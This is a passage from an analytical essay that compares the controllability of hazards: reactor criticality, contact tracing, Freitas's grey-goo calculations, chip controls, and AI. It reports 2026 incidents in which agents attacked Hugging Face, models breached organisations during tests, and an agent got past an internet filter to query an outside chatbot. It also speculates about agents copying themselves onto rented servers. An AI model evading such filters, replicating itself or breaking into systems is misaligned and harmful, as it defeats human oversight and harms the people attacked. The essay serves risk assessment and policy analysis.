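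This safety margin depends on the fuel. The Department of Energy's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* gives the delayed share for plutonium-239 as 0.21 per cent, less than a third of the share for uranium-235. A reactor running only on plutonium-239 would therefore become prompt critical at a k of about 1.002.

In a bomb, the delayed neutrons come far too late to matter. Even the fastest group has a half-life of 0.23 seconds, while dozens of fission generations take a millionth of a second, according to the US Department of Defense's *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects*. People can therefore control a bomb only before the chain reaction starts, for example by guarding the fissile material or locking the weapon.

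Other hazards may also have a slow step that limits the speed of the whole process. In AI development, that step could be the training run, which may take three months or more. If developers found a way to improve models continuously during use, anyone relying on the length of training runs for time to react would need a new plan.

### How fast and how large a response has to be

Pates, Ferragut and colleagues (2022), in *Respect the Unstable*, use control engineering to study contact tracing. In their basic model, tracers isolate a share α of infected people after a delay of D days. If people stay infectious for L days on average, each case infects

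R = R0 × (1 − α × e^(−D/L))

others. This is the isolation formula from step three, with θ now standing for the share of transmission that happens before the tracers act.

In the main example, R0 is 3, people stay infectious for ten days on average, and tracers reach 80 per cent of cases. Without tracing, cases double every 3.5 days.

| Delay before isolation | New infections per case |
|---|---|
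| None | 0.60 |
| 1 day | 0.83 |
| 2 days | 1.04 |
| 5 days | 1.54 |

The outbreak stops shrinking once the delay exceeds 1.8 days. In a simulation with a two-day delay, infections rose tenfold before they came under control, and with a five-day delay, the epidemic was not very different from one with no tracing. Tracing also fails in this model if tracers reach fewer than two-thirds of cases, even when they isolate people instantly.

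Pates and colleagues also derive a more general limit. Tracing is a feedback process, because health workers keep adjusting what they do in response to new cases. Any such process can amplify disturbances, such as a missed case or a group of infected travellers. They show that the worst amplification is at least 2^(D/T), the same factor by which an uncontrolled outbreak would grow during the delay. Control engineers usually want the worst amplification below a threshold between 1.2 and 2. Keeping it below 1.2 requires a delay of no more than about a quarter of the doubling time, or 0.9 days in this example.

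Meeting the quarter rule is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it. The rule applies beyond the basic model to a wide range of epidemic models that begin with exponential growth, and Pates and colleagues show that nonlinear effects can only make the amplification worse.

A crude but strong measure may work where careful adjustment fails. In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, Casella (2020) analysed governments that based their decisions on daily test reports. Long delays, unstable growth and uncertain data could together defeat attempts to hold an epidemic at a tolerable level, but attempts to suppress it altogether could succeed if the measures were strong enough and began early. A government that cuts R to 0.5 can miscount cases and still see them fall, while one aiming for exactly 1 has almost no room for error.

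A fast response can also fail because it is too small. In another model from Pates and colleagues, tracers isolate infected people after two days on average but can handle only a limited number at once. Suppose a city of a million people has enough tracers to handle 1,000 cases at a time. With an R0 of 3, they can contain an outbreak of up to 2,500 infected people, because isolating 1,000 of them at a time prevents enough infections to stop the outbreak from growing. An outbreak that starts with 2,000 infected people dies out, while one that starts with 3,000 becomes an epidemic.

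That limit applies only if tracers spend all their time on infected people. Pates and colleagues report that tracers in Uruguay had to follow up about ten uninfected contacts for each infected one. Including these contacts lowers the limit from 2,500 infected people to about 160, because they take up nearly all the tracers' time. An outbreak of 500, which was easy to control in the simpler model, now overwhelms the tracers.

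People who monitor AI agents can run out of capacity in the same way. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files before and during the July attack on Hugging Face. Reading them at one minute each would take one person 29 working weeks. Automated filters can cut the number, but each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, just as each uninfected contact takes up a tracer's.

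### Why the reproduction number and growth rate are not enough

An outbreak is shrinking if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, but this doesn't show how easily it could start growing again. *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?* (Parag, 2024) proposes two measures for this. The gain margin is the factor by which infections could increase, for instance because of a more contagious variant, before a controlled outbreak stopped shrinking. The delay margin is the extra delay in intervening that would have the same effect. If the gain margin is 2 and the delay margin is seven days, the outbreak stays under control unless infections double or the intervention comes more than a week late. A growing outbreak has a gain margin below 1. A value of ½ means health workers have to halve infections to stop the growth.

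If an intervention immediately reduces all infections by the same proportion, the gain margin is 1/R, so it depends only on the reproduction number, R. But real interventions usually also change when infections happen. Isolating patients, for example, mostly prevents late infections, so the remaining infections follow one another sooner.

In one of Parag's examples, R is 4 and an intervention cuts infections to an eighth, so each case infects 0.5 others on average and the gain margin is 2. In one version of the intervention, infections behave as the reproduction number would suggest, and the outbreak stays stable however long the delay. In the other, the intervention also shortens the time between infections to roughly two days. Infections then swing up and down, and for one of the timing patterns Parag tested, the delay margin is about 4.2 days, so a delay of 3.5 days brings the outbreak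 close to instability. Health officials could not have detected this difference from the reproduction number, which is the same in both versions, or from the long-term growth rate, which is similar.

Parag also examines interventions that reach only some infections. If R is 5, isolating known cases can control the outbreak only if health workers find more than 80 per cent of infections. The threshold is 1 − 1/R, which also gives the two-thirds in Pates and colleagues' example.

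Targeting the most infectious people has a similar limit. It works only if the infections it doesn't target would die out on their own. Suppose 5 per cent of infections are in superspreaders, who infect far more people than usual, and everyone else infects 1.1 others on average. Even if health workers stopped the superspreaders from infecting anybody, each case would still lead to about 1.05 new ones on average, so the outbreak would keep growing, however infectious the superspreaders had been.

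These results still need testing against real outbreaks. Parlangeli (2024), in *Treating Epidemics as Feedback Loops*, says that the model covers only the early stage of an epidemic, leaves out chance, and works for continuous measures such as quarantine but not for sudden ones such as lockdowns. Alfio Quarteroni, a mathematician quoted in the article, praises the approach but says he would welcome validation on a real epidemic. An assessor can still use the two questions behind the margins for other hazards, asking how much stronger the hazard could become, and how much later the response could come, before the response fails.

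### An audit law and the pauses of 2026

Illinois signed a law on auditing AI developers in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, about 18 months later. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow about 23-fold in that time. With the doubling times of three to seven months considered in step one, they would grow between 6-fold and 64-fold.

The 23-fold figure doesn't mean that AI will be 23 times as harmful. A person can write a convincing fraudulent email in a few minutes, so a system that can already do it gains little from a longer horizon. Another kind of harm might require a project of several weeks, which a system couldn't complete until its horizon was long enough. The amount of harm also depends on how many people misuse the systems and how well defenders use them. The figure is therefore most useful as a warning about how outdated a rule written in 2026 could be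 by the time it takes effect.

A rule that lists specific dangerous abilities can become outdated faster than one that requires audits. An auditor in 2028 can examine whatever models a developer has by then, but a fixed list from 2026 might omit the abilities that matter most.

Under Pates and colleagues' quarter rule, someone trying to steer a process that doubles every four months has about a month to measure it, decide what to do and act. Legislatures rarely work that fast. The comparison is loose, because the rule concerns feedback control and nobody is trying to hold AI time horizons at a particular level. But it suggests that lawmakers should leave frequent adjustments to a body that can act within weeks.

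AI companies can respond much faster within their own laboratories. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It announced the pause on 18 August, 36 days after the attack ended, and Axios reported it in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its September 2026 account, "Path to Astra".

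On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", July 2026). In a post on 31 August, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. If the first breach happened in April, the public learned of it at least three months later, a delay close to a full doubling time.

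OpenAI's next pause was broader and came sooner after the incident. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs", traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026), in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites", instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI gave no date for resuming but said it first had to be confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

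Five days is a very short delay for a process that doubles every four months, because it grows only about 3 per cent in that time. But all these pauses followed incidents, so they are evidence that companies can stop quickly after something goes wrong, but not that they will stop beforehand.

The pauses also did little to slow AI progress directly. If a company loses two weeks and then continues at its old pace, its time horizon at any later date is about 8 per cent shorter than it would have been without the pause. The main benefit of a short pause is whatever the company fixes before it resumes. A pause in training doesn't recall models that customers already have.

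Competition can make a longer pause hard to sustain. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Parag's result about targeted control suggests that a pause at one company won't stop the industry's growth if the companies that keep going can sustain it by themselves.

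### Choosing a safeguard by the property it changes

A safeguard should change the property that makes a hazard hard to manage. For example, natural gas has almost no smell, so people used to have no warning of a leak. After a gas explosion killed about 300 people at a school in New London, Texas, in 1937, Texas required suppliers to add a strong-smelling chemical. American rules now require the smell to be detectable at a fifth of the concentration at which the gas can explode. The gas burns just as well, but people can detect a leak in time to leave or turn off the supply.

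When growth is too fast for people to respond, designers can build the response into the technology. TRIGA research reactors use fuel that contains hydrogen. As the fuel heats up, the hydrogen passes more energy to the neutrons, which makes them less likely to split uranium nuclei, so the chain reaction slows within thousandths of a second. Making an ordinary reactor prompt critical would be a serious accident, but the IAEA notes that operators of TRIGA reactors do it deliberately to produce short pulses of power.

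Other changes to nuclear fuel make it easier to control. Since 1978, an American programme has helped research reactors switch from highly enriched uranium to fuel with less than 20 per cent uranium-235, which is not practical for making a bomb. A thief would have to enrich the fuel further. This is a strong safeguard against a criminal group without an enrichment plant, but a much weaker one against a government that has a plant, because enriching natural uranium to 20 per cent already takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

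The value of a built-in safeguard depends on how hard it is to undo. Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can keep that safeguard in place. If the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone with the file can train the model further and remove much of the refusal behaviour, often at low cost. Retraining a small open-weight model may take one rented server, whereas re-enriching diluted uranium takes an industrial plant.

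Screening DNA orders is a safeguard that works before the hazard starts to grow. Many companies that make DNA to order check the requested sequence against lists of dangerous organisms and verify that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. The doubling time of a possible outbreak doesn't affect these checks, because nobody is infected yet. If a check takes an extra week, the main drawback is the delay for an honest researcher.

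The weakness of screening is incomplete coverage. If four-fifths of suppliers check their orders, a buyer who chooses a supplier at random has an 80 per cent chance of being checked, but one who wants to avoid checks can look for a supplier in the remaining fifth. Voluntary screening therefore gives less protection than its market share suggests, and there is a good case for making it compulsory.

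When a hazard can grow faster than any possible response, safeguards that act before growth starts should usually come first. For slower hazards, waiting for a signal and then responding may take fewer resources. Contact tracing can work when tracers reach people within a day and cases double every two weeks, but it would be a poor choice if cases doubled every day.

### Controlling AI through chips

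In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can regulate AI through the chips used to train and run it, for four reasons. Large collections of chips are detectable because they need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning suppliers can refuse to deliver them to particular customers. They are quantifiable, so officials can count them and limit the computation they perform. Finally, only a few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and both depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

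Algorithms and training data, the other main ingredients of AI, are much harder to control than chips. A government can block a shipment of chips, but it can't take back an algorithm that thousands of researchers have read, and people can copy training data almost for free. Chips resemble enriched uranium in that governments can block shipments of both, but chips have far more peaceful uses, so controlling them places a much heavier burden on people who mean no harm. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could also threaten privacy and concentrate power.

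Excluding buyers is difficult in practice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases in that time. Smugglers can hide a few hundred chips fairly easily, but 30,000 need a large data centre, which is harder to hide. Chip controls are therefore best suited to limiting very large projects.

The first major objection to chip controls is that training keeps getting cheaper. By the estimates in step two, within one to four years the example run could need only 300 chips, which is few enough to smuggle. But the same improvements help the largest developers, who will probably reach dangerous capabilities first. Chip controls can then delay smaller groups for a year or more. How useful the delay is depends on what defenders do with it, such as whether they fix the software flaws that the new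 models can find.

Published models are a more serious problem for this approach. People without the chips to train a leading model can often wait less than a year for a comparable open-weight one (step two), and no government can recall every copy of a published file. Keeping chip controls effective therefore also requires deciding which models developers may publish.

After a model is published, chips still limit how many copies can run at once. Running a million copies of step two's trillion-parameter model would take eight million chips and about 11 gigawatts of power. That is roughly 12 times the power of the largest data centre in Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" (September 2026). Governments could probably detect and prevent a deployment that large. But a single copy needs only one rented server, so chip controls offer almost no protection against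 harm that one copy could do.

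## A complete assessment with numbers: self-replicating nanomachines

A self-replicating nanomachine would be a robot smaller than most bacteria that builds copies of itself out of whatever surrounds it. Nobody has built one. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that such machines, if they could feed on living things, might reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People came to call this the "grey goo" problem. Bill Joy later revived the worry in *Wired*. Shortly afterward, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) presented calculations of how fast the destruction could happen. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for eating an ecosystem.

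The paper is a rare assessment that puts numbers on growth, distance, materials, energy and detection for a single hazard. Freitas had no machine to measure, so he worked from physical constants and Drexler's unbuilt designs, which makes some of his inputs much more certain than others.

### Growth, distance and materials

Freitas starts with the smallest machine that he thinks could copy itself unaided. It has about 70 million atoms and two arms that each place a million atoms a second. Placing the atoms would take 35 seconds, and he estimates that the whole copying process would take at least about 100 seconds. The fastest-growing bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves.

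All living things together weigh about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, of which 23 per cent is carbon, the main ingredient of the machines. To use up that carbon, a single machine weighing 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms has to multiply into 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of machines. Freitas calculates that this takes 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours, if nothing slows the replication.

This figure assumes that each new part starts working as soon as it is in place, so the total mass grows 2.7-fold every 100 seconds. If a machine can't help build others until it is complete, the mass only doubles every 100 seconds, and the necessary 109 doublings take three hours. The difference matters little here, because most of the other limits would make replication take much longer.

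Distance is one limit on how fast the machines could spread. Machines this small would drift with the wind at about 10 metres a second, and would need about 30 days to cover the Earth from a single release site. The time falls with the square root of the number of evenly spaced sites, to three days from 100 sites, six hours from 10,000 and 40 minutes from a million. Distance would therefore slow an accident at one laboratory far more than a planned attack, so an assessor should give the two cases separate entries.

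Materials are a weaker limit than one might expect. Drexler's designs contain up to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while living matter contains about 0.2 per cent, so machines might take up to 41 times as long to collect enough sulphur, which would stretch two hours to about three and a half days. A designer could probably reduce the delay by using less sulphur. Oxygen wouldn't run out, since burning the entire biosphere would use only about 0.5 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

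Living matter also supplies energy. A square metre of land carries about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in plants and other organisms, at least ten times what sunlight delivers there in an eight-hour day. Rock has plenty of silicon and aluminium but very little usable energy, so Freitas worries more about nanomachines consuming living matter than rock.

### Heat as the binding limit

Building machines gives off heat. Freitas assumes 100 megajoules for every kilogram of machine, which is Drexler's estimate for designs that make no special effort to save energy. The first few tonnes of machines would hardly warm anything. But the heat grows as fast as the machines do, and the Earth can shed more heat only by getting warmer. The heat it radiates is

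P = 4πR² × ε × σ × T^4

where R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant and ε is a measure of how well the surface radiates, which Freitas sets at 0.97. In this simple model, which ignores greenhouse gases, sunlight alone keeps the surface at 281 kelvins. If the surface warms by 4°C, to 285 kelvins, it radiates about 10^16 watts more. At 100 megajoules a kilogram, that is enough for about 100,000 tonnes of new machines a second.

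Machines that stay within a temperature limit can't keep growing exponentially. Once they reach the limit, they add the same mass every second, so growth is linear and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

Freitas works through a case in which the machines warm the Earth to no more than 300 kelvins, 19°C above the starting point. They reach that limit when they weigh 5 × 10^10 kilogrammes, only 0.001 per cent of all biomass. Starting from one machine, this takes less than two hours. The 17 doublings needed to convert the rest of the biomass take about seven months. If the machines warm the Earth by no more than 4°C, they reach the limit even sooner, at about 0.0002 per cent of biomass, and Freitas says the whole conversion takes about 20 months.

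| What limits the conversion | Time to convert the biosphere |
|---|---|
| Copying speed only | 2 hours |
| Wind speed, from 10,000 sites | 6 hours |
| Shortage of sulphur | up to 3.6 days |
| Wind speed, from one site | 30 days |
| Heat, with 19°C of warming | 7 months |
| Heat, with 4°C of warming | 20 months |

The 20-month figure doesn't quite fit the rest of the paper. In Freitas's table of results, it is the length of the last doubling alone. He also says the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, and uses this rule to get seven months in the warmer case. By the same rule, the 4°C case would take more than three years.

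But the table's values seem to include too much heat. The calculation gives these values only if the last doubling releases 5 × 10^23 joules, the heat from converting the entire biosphere, but half the biosphere has already become machines when that doubling starts. With half the heat, the last doubling takes about ten months and the whole process about 20 months. The abstract's figure is then about right, but the seven months in the warmer case should be closer to four.

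A bigger discrepancy is in the final mass of the machines. In the growth calculation, they end up weighing 23 per cent of the original biomass, but in the heat calculation, all of the biomass becomes machines. If only 23 per cent does, and the machines give off 100 megajoules for each kilogram built, the 4°C case takes less than five months. Freitas's estimate of the chemical energy in all living matter, about 10^23 joules, supports the shorter time, because the machines can't add more heat than the biomass they consume contains, and any sunlight they capture would have warmed the Earth anyway. Heat is still the binding limit by a wide margin, but 20 months looks too long.

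### How early anyone could notice

The heat that slows the machines down also makes them detectable. Freitas considers 4°C of warming close to the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, and faster machines would produce more heat. He recommends using satellites to monitor the Earth's entire surface in infrared for fast-growing hot spots.

Machines could give off less heat by working slowly, but plants would regrow in the meantime. Freitas estimates that the biosphere could replace between 0.4 and 10 per cent of its mass each year, so machines that destroyed less than this might never reduce its total mass. Machines slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would need many years to consume the biosphere, and people could also find them by sampling soil and water.

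He then examines machines that first multiply outside living matter. On the sea floor, they could feed on methane deposits. Existing instruments could detect the resulting change in water temperature once the machines totaled about 20,000 tonnes worldwide, before they had used a billionth of the available carbon. Machines built from rock and powered by sunlight would take about 2.6 years to match the weight of the biosphere.

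Airborne machines leave the least time to respond. Freitas imagines solar-powered dust that takes its carbon from carbon dioxide and copies itself every 2,750 seconds. After about 1.85 days, the dust blocks 1 per cent of sunlight, which instruments can measure. About three and a half hours later, it blocks all sunlight. More sensitive monitors might detect a hundred-millionth as much dust, giving about 14 hours' warning.

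Freitas also designs a response for this case, in which aircraft or rockets release tiny robots above the dust from a million sites, 88 kilograms at each, and the robots sink through the air holding a fine net. One sweep takes about 24 hours, so the sky would go dark before the first sweep ended, even with the earlier warning. Without sunlight, however, the dust can't grow exponentially, and it would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. The defenders could catch up if somebody had already made the 88,000 tonnes of robots, but otherwise three and a half hours' notice would be nearly worthless.

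Freitas concludes that early detection appears possible in every scenario he examined and would allow an effective defence. He calls for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves outside a controlled setting, and for long-term research into defences.

### Objections to the margin of safety

Within weeks, readers were arguing about the paper on internet mailing lists. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) praised Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but thought the numbers didn't support his reassuring conclusion.

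Finney first objects that 20 months is a poor estimate of how long defenders would have. The machines would take that long only if they had to consume the whole biosphere unnoticed, and people would notice the loss of New York whatever the global temperature was. Once somebody had seen the machines, limiting their heat would no longer help to hide them.

He also questions the 100 megajoules. Plants fix carbon for about 38 megajoules a kilogram, and Drexler thought 0.1 might be possible in theory. At 10 megajoules, the seven months becomes about three weeks. A designer who wanted the machines to avoid detection would have a strong reason to make them efficient, so an estimate based on designs made without regard to efficiency may be wrong to use.

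Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed the paper before publication, answered the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000). He argued that machines can't be both fast and efficient, because chemical steps that waste little energy have to run slowly, and he knew of no evidence for a way around this. If he is right, lowering the heat per kilogram in the calculation would also raise the copying time above 100 seconds, so a very efficient machine would be limited by its copying speed instead of by heat. Neither side had a working design, so the disagreement is about what future engineers could achieve. Finney's 10 megajoules is only modestly better than what plants already achieve.

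Finney also complained that Freitas treats detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy. One proposed defence is a fleet of 10^21 robots that would check every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet the attackers in the same paper are less efficient than green plants. He argued that cruder machines could have destroyed the world many times over by the time anyone could build the fleet.

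Bradbury replied that monitoring could begin with existing heat sensors and improve along with the threat. He also argued that people with prepared defences can deploy them in days or weeks, so seven months is as good as 20, and that even 20 months may not be enough for people who haven't prepared any. This weakens the paper's emphasis on months.

Yudkowsky (2000) sided with Finney in another post titled *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. He doubted that military machines would wait for a net to sweep them up. He argued that showing a defence works against a passive target is like showing that a computer rejects wrong passwords and concluding that the internet is secure. Bradbury, who quoted the full post in reply, answered that a machine busy hiding has less time to copy itself, and that defenders who find one can call for help. This may well be true, but only if the defenders outnumber the attackers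 at the start.

Yudkowsky also noticed that a cautious assumption can become incautious when the question changes. Freitas assumed that an airborne machine would be disabled if ultraviolet light broke a single chemical bond. This is prudent when trying to prove that such machines could work, because it makes the task harder. But it errs toward understating the greatest danger they could pose, because tougher machines need less shielding and so can be smaller and copy themselves faster.

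In this case the error is fairly small. In the one comparison Freitas gives, for a machine that copies itself only once, tolerating 100 broken bonds reduces the radius from 230 to 175 nanometres. The time between 1 per cent and total darkness would then fall from about 2.9 to 2.2 hours.

### Later proposals for prevention and defence

Four years later, Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, put more weight on prevention. They wanted governments to ban the most dangerous kinds of replicating machine and allow safer kinds under regulation. They describe two ways to make a machine safe by design. It can depend on instructions broadcast from outside, so that it stops copying itself when the broadcast stops, or it can need an artificial ingredient that doesn't exist in nature. Both remove a resource that uncontrolled growth would need. Freitas and Merkle accept that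 neither would stop somebody from deliberately building a machine without these safeguards, so they also wanted monitoring and defences in place beforehand.

They still considered countermeasures feasible, but said that developing and deploying them would take significant effort. They also quoted Joy's reply to the original paper, in which he said that any shield of defensive nanomachines seemed so "outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

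Freitas later became slightly more cautious. The 2004 book compares the response to a nanotechnology accident with the way cities deal with fires, from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of aircraft, and predicts that the response will be equally effective. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, repeats the passage but says only that the response "may be" equally effective. It adds that the biosphere can take a long time to adapt to a new replicator, as it does with invasive species, so people may have to intervene to prevent severe damage.

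Drexler had come to regret the name "grey goo". In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he writes that runaway replication doesn't break any physical law, but too much attention to it has distracted people from more pressing issues. Designers of molecular manufacturing had begun to abandon small self-replicating machines more than a decade earlier. That makes an accident less likely, but a deliberately built replicator would be just as fast.

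### Total conversion and unacceptable harm

The strongest objection to the heat limit is that machines can kill living things without converting them. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested that a machine might turn 10 per cent of the nearby biomass into copies and cut up or store the rest. It would then give off roughly a tenth of the heat for the same destruction, so the damage could spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's limit allows, taking two months instead of twenty. If Finney is also right about 10 megajoules, the two factors multiply, and the seven-month case would take about two days.

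McCluskey saw no reason to think that 10 per cent was the most dangerous choice, and Freitas's own paper suggests that it isn't. In a section on malicious attacks, Freitas considers machines that multiply quietly and then switch to destroying. He calculates that machines weighing 0.06 per cent of a person's body weight could kill them in one second. He therefore knew that destruction needs far less machinery than conversion, but he didn't recalculate the heat limit for it. He and Merkle didn't do so in their later safety discussions either.

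The heat limit also gives living things little protection. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (Kurzweil, 2006) describes an attack in which machines spread thinly around the world over several weeks and then multiply in place, doubling about 50 times in 90 minutes. The calculation leaves out heat, which would probably stop machines growing that fast before they finished. If the heat stayed where they released it, Freitas's figures for heat capacity imply that they would bring living matter to the boiling point of water when they made up only about 0.25 per cent of its mass. This would ruin the machines' food supply, but it would also kill the plants and animals.

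McCluskey also denied that early detection ensures containment. People have detected wildfires and invasions early and still suffered terrible losses, and he saw no obvious reason why technology for containing such machines should improve faster than technology for attacking with them. Freitas argues for defence partly on the grounds that destroying a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. That is plausible once defenders have found a machine, but they also have to find enough machines in time and avoid harming whatever the machines are hidden in.

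Freitas calculated how long it would take to convert everything, which is a well-defined physical question, but people would consider the harm unacceptable long before that. Even in his slowest case, the 4°C one, the heat limit allows 100,000 tonnes of new machines a second. Everyone alive today weighs about 400 million tonnes in total, so the machines could add that much mass in just over an hour. McCluskey proposed basing the limit on the least energy needed to disable living matter, including the energy to build the machines that do it. Nobody in the exchange worked out that number, though it would be a much better measure of the danger than the time to total conversion.

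## AI set beside fire, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens

The last step of the procedure is to compare profiles one property at a time. AI needs three columns, because its hazards differ from each other about as much as a house fire differs from a bomb, and an assessor would learn very little from a single column for "AI". The first column is for a frontier training programme, which is a company's effort to build a model more capable than any before it. The second is for a published model in a misuser's hands, which is a file that somebody has downloaded and wants to use for harm. The third is for an agent copying itself, which is a running system that obtains servers and starts new copies on them without permission.

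In the table, "measured" means somebody has observed the value, "modelled" means it comes from a formula or a calculation with realistic inputs, and "guessed" means it rests on judgement or invented numbers. The pathogen column uses values for natural diseases, mostly influenza with an R0 of 2, because nobody has data from an outbreak of an engineered pathogen.

| | Fire | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Frontier training programme | Published model, misused | Agent copying itself |
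|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Heat rises with the square of time, reaching 1 MW in 150 seconds (modelled) | Fissions double every 10 nanoseconds (modelled) | Cases double every 2.1 days (modelled) | Time horizon doubles every 4 months (measured) | Ability stays fixed; holders could reach a million within weeks (guessed) | Each copy pays for another in 5 to 28 days (guessed) |
| Resources | Air through one door supports 3.4 MW (modelled) | 64 kg of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb (measured) | People without immunity; new infections peak once half have caught it (modelled) | 30,000 chips and 42 MW for three months (modelled) | One server at $20 an hour (modelled) | Earnings above $480 a day per copy (guessed) |
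| Spatial reach | Embers travel a kilometre or more (measured) | Most houses within 1.7 km at 15 kilotons; fallout much farther (modelled) | Worldwide; 90 per cent fewer infected arrivals gains a week (modelled) | One site, until somebody copies the file in about two hours (modelled) | Worldwide, after a download of ten minutes to two hours (modelled) | Any suitable server it can rent or break into (guessed) |
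| Detectability | Alarm about 100 seconds before flashover (modelled) | Tests above 500 tons of TNT (measured) | 30 to 50 per cent of transmission comes from people without symptoms (modelled) | Construction visible for a year or more (guessed) | Possibly no signal before the harm (guessed) | A week to trace one attack to its source (measured, one case) |
| Controllability | A delay of 135 seconds after the alarm allows 16-fold growth (modelled) | Nobody can stop the chain reaction, but only nine states have the bomb (measured) | Tracing fails after a delay of 1.8 days if R0 is 3 (modelled) | One company paused within five days (measured, one case) | No recall, but closed models give 4 to 8 months' notice (measured) | Closing accounts within three weeks works at 28 days a copy, not at 5 (guessed) |

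Fissions double about 10^15 times as fast as AI time horizons, but the number of doublings that fit into the response delay is more useful for judging control. Time horizons double 4.5 times in the 18 months before Illinois's AI audits begin, and influenza doubles 4.5 times in nine and a half days. Relative to the growth of the hazard, a legislature that takes 18 months to regulate AI training is therefore about as slow as a health service that takes nine and a half days to respond to influenza. A company that pauses training within five days is as quick as a health service that responds in two hours. The same training programme can be fairly controllable for the company running it but barely controllable for a parliament.

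Growth matters much less for a published model. People with influenza infect others, but downloading a model doesn't make anyone else download it, and the file doesn't improve while it sits on a disk. Suppose a million people download a model and one in 100,000 of them has the wish and the skill to cause a disaster with it. That makes ten dangerous people, whether the downloads took a week or a year. The important entries in this column are the resource requirement of a single server, which excludes almost nobody, and the lack of a detectable signal. The table has no row for how much harm each of the ten could do, which may matter even more.

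The agent column has the weakest evidence. Four of its five cells are guesses, and the only measurement comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents broke into the company's systems, and breaking in is different from self-copying. The growth and resource cells both depend on whether a copy earns more than the cost of its server, the threshold from step two.

### Which precautions carry over

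Fires start often, usually stay small and are easy for anyone to recognise. American fire departments respond to more than a million a year. Cities therefore accept that some fires will start, use building codes to slow their spread and keep brigades ready to put them out. Because there are so many fires, people can also learn from mistakes. In 1911, a fire at the Triangle garment factory in New York killed 146 people, many of them trapped behind a locked door, and the state passed dozens of new factory laws over the next few years.

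Nobody can stop a nuclear explosion once it starts, so governments guard the enriched uranium and plutonium needed to make one. They can't control a pathogen this way because it multiplies in people. However, an outbreak takes weeks to become large, which leaves time for early warning and for health workers with spare capacity to respond.

The nuclear precaution is the best fit for a frontier training programme, because the developer needs tens of thousands of chips that governments can count. It will protect less each year as training gets cheaper. Something like a building code also makes sense. Before a training run begins, a regulator could require the developer to show that its security works and that it can halt the run, much as a building must pass inspection before anyone moves in. The people writing the code have less to learn from, though, because AI has had far fewer accidents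 than buildings have had fires.

Restricting access, as governments do with nuclear material, is nearly useless against a misuser who already has the model's weights. It can work only before the weights are published, when a developer or regulator can still keep a dangerous model private. After that, fire codes are a better guide, because they make the surroundings harder to burn. Similarly, software companies can fix the flaws a model could exploit, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. The best closed models usually reach a capability four to eight months before an open-weight model does, which gives defenders some warning. That may be plenty of time to update a web browser, but it is probably far too little to replace a hospital's old computers.

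An AI agent that copies itself requires the same kind of precautions as a pathogen. Hosting companies should search for unauthorised copies before they cause damage, and they need enough staff and automatic tools to close many accounts at once. They could also apply a version of material control by checking who rents their large servers, which would make it harder and more expensive for each copy to get one. If a server cost more than a copy earns, the growth would stop. Developers can also keep test systems apart from the internet, much as a fire door contains a fire, though such barriers can fail, as OpenAI's internet filter did in September 2026.

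### Four older technologies

Other writers have compared AI with different things and reached different conclusions, often because they treat different properties as decisive or have different AI hazards in mind.

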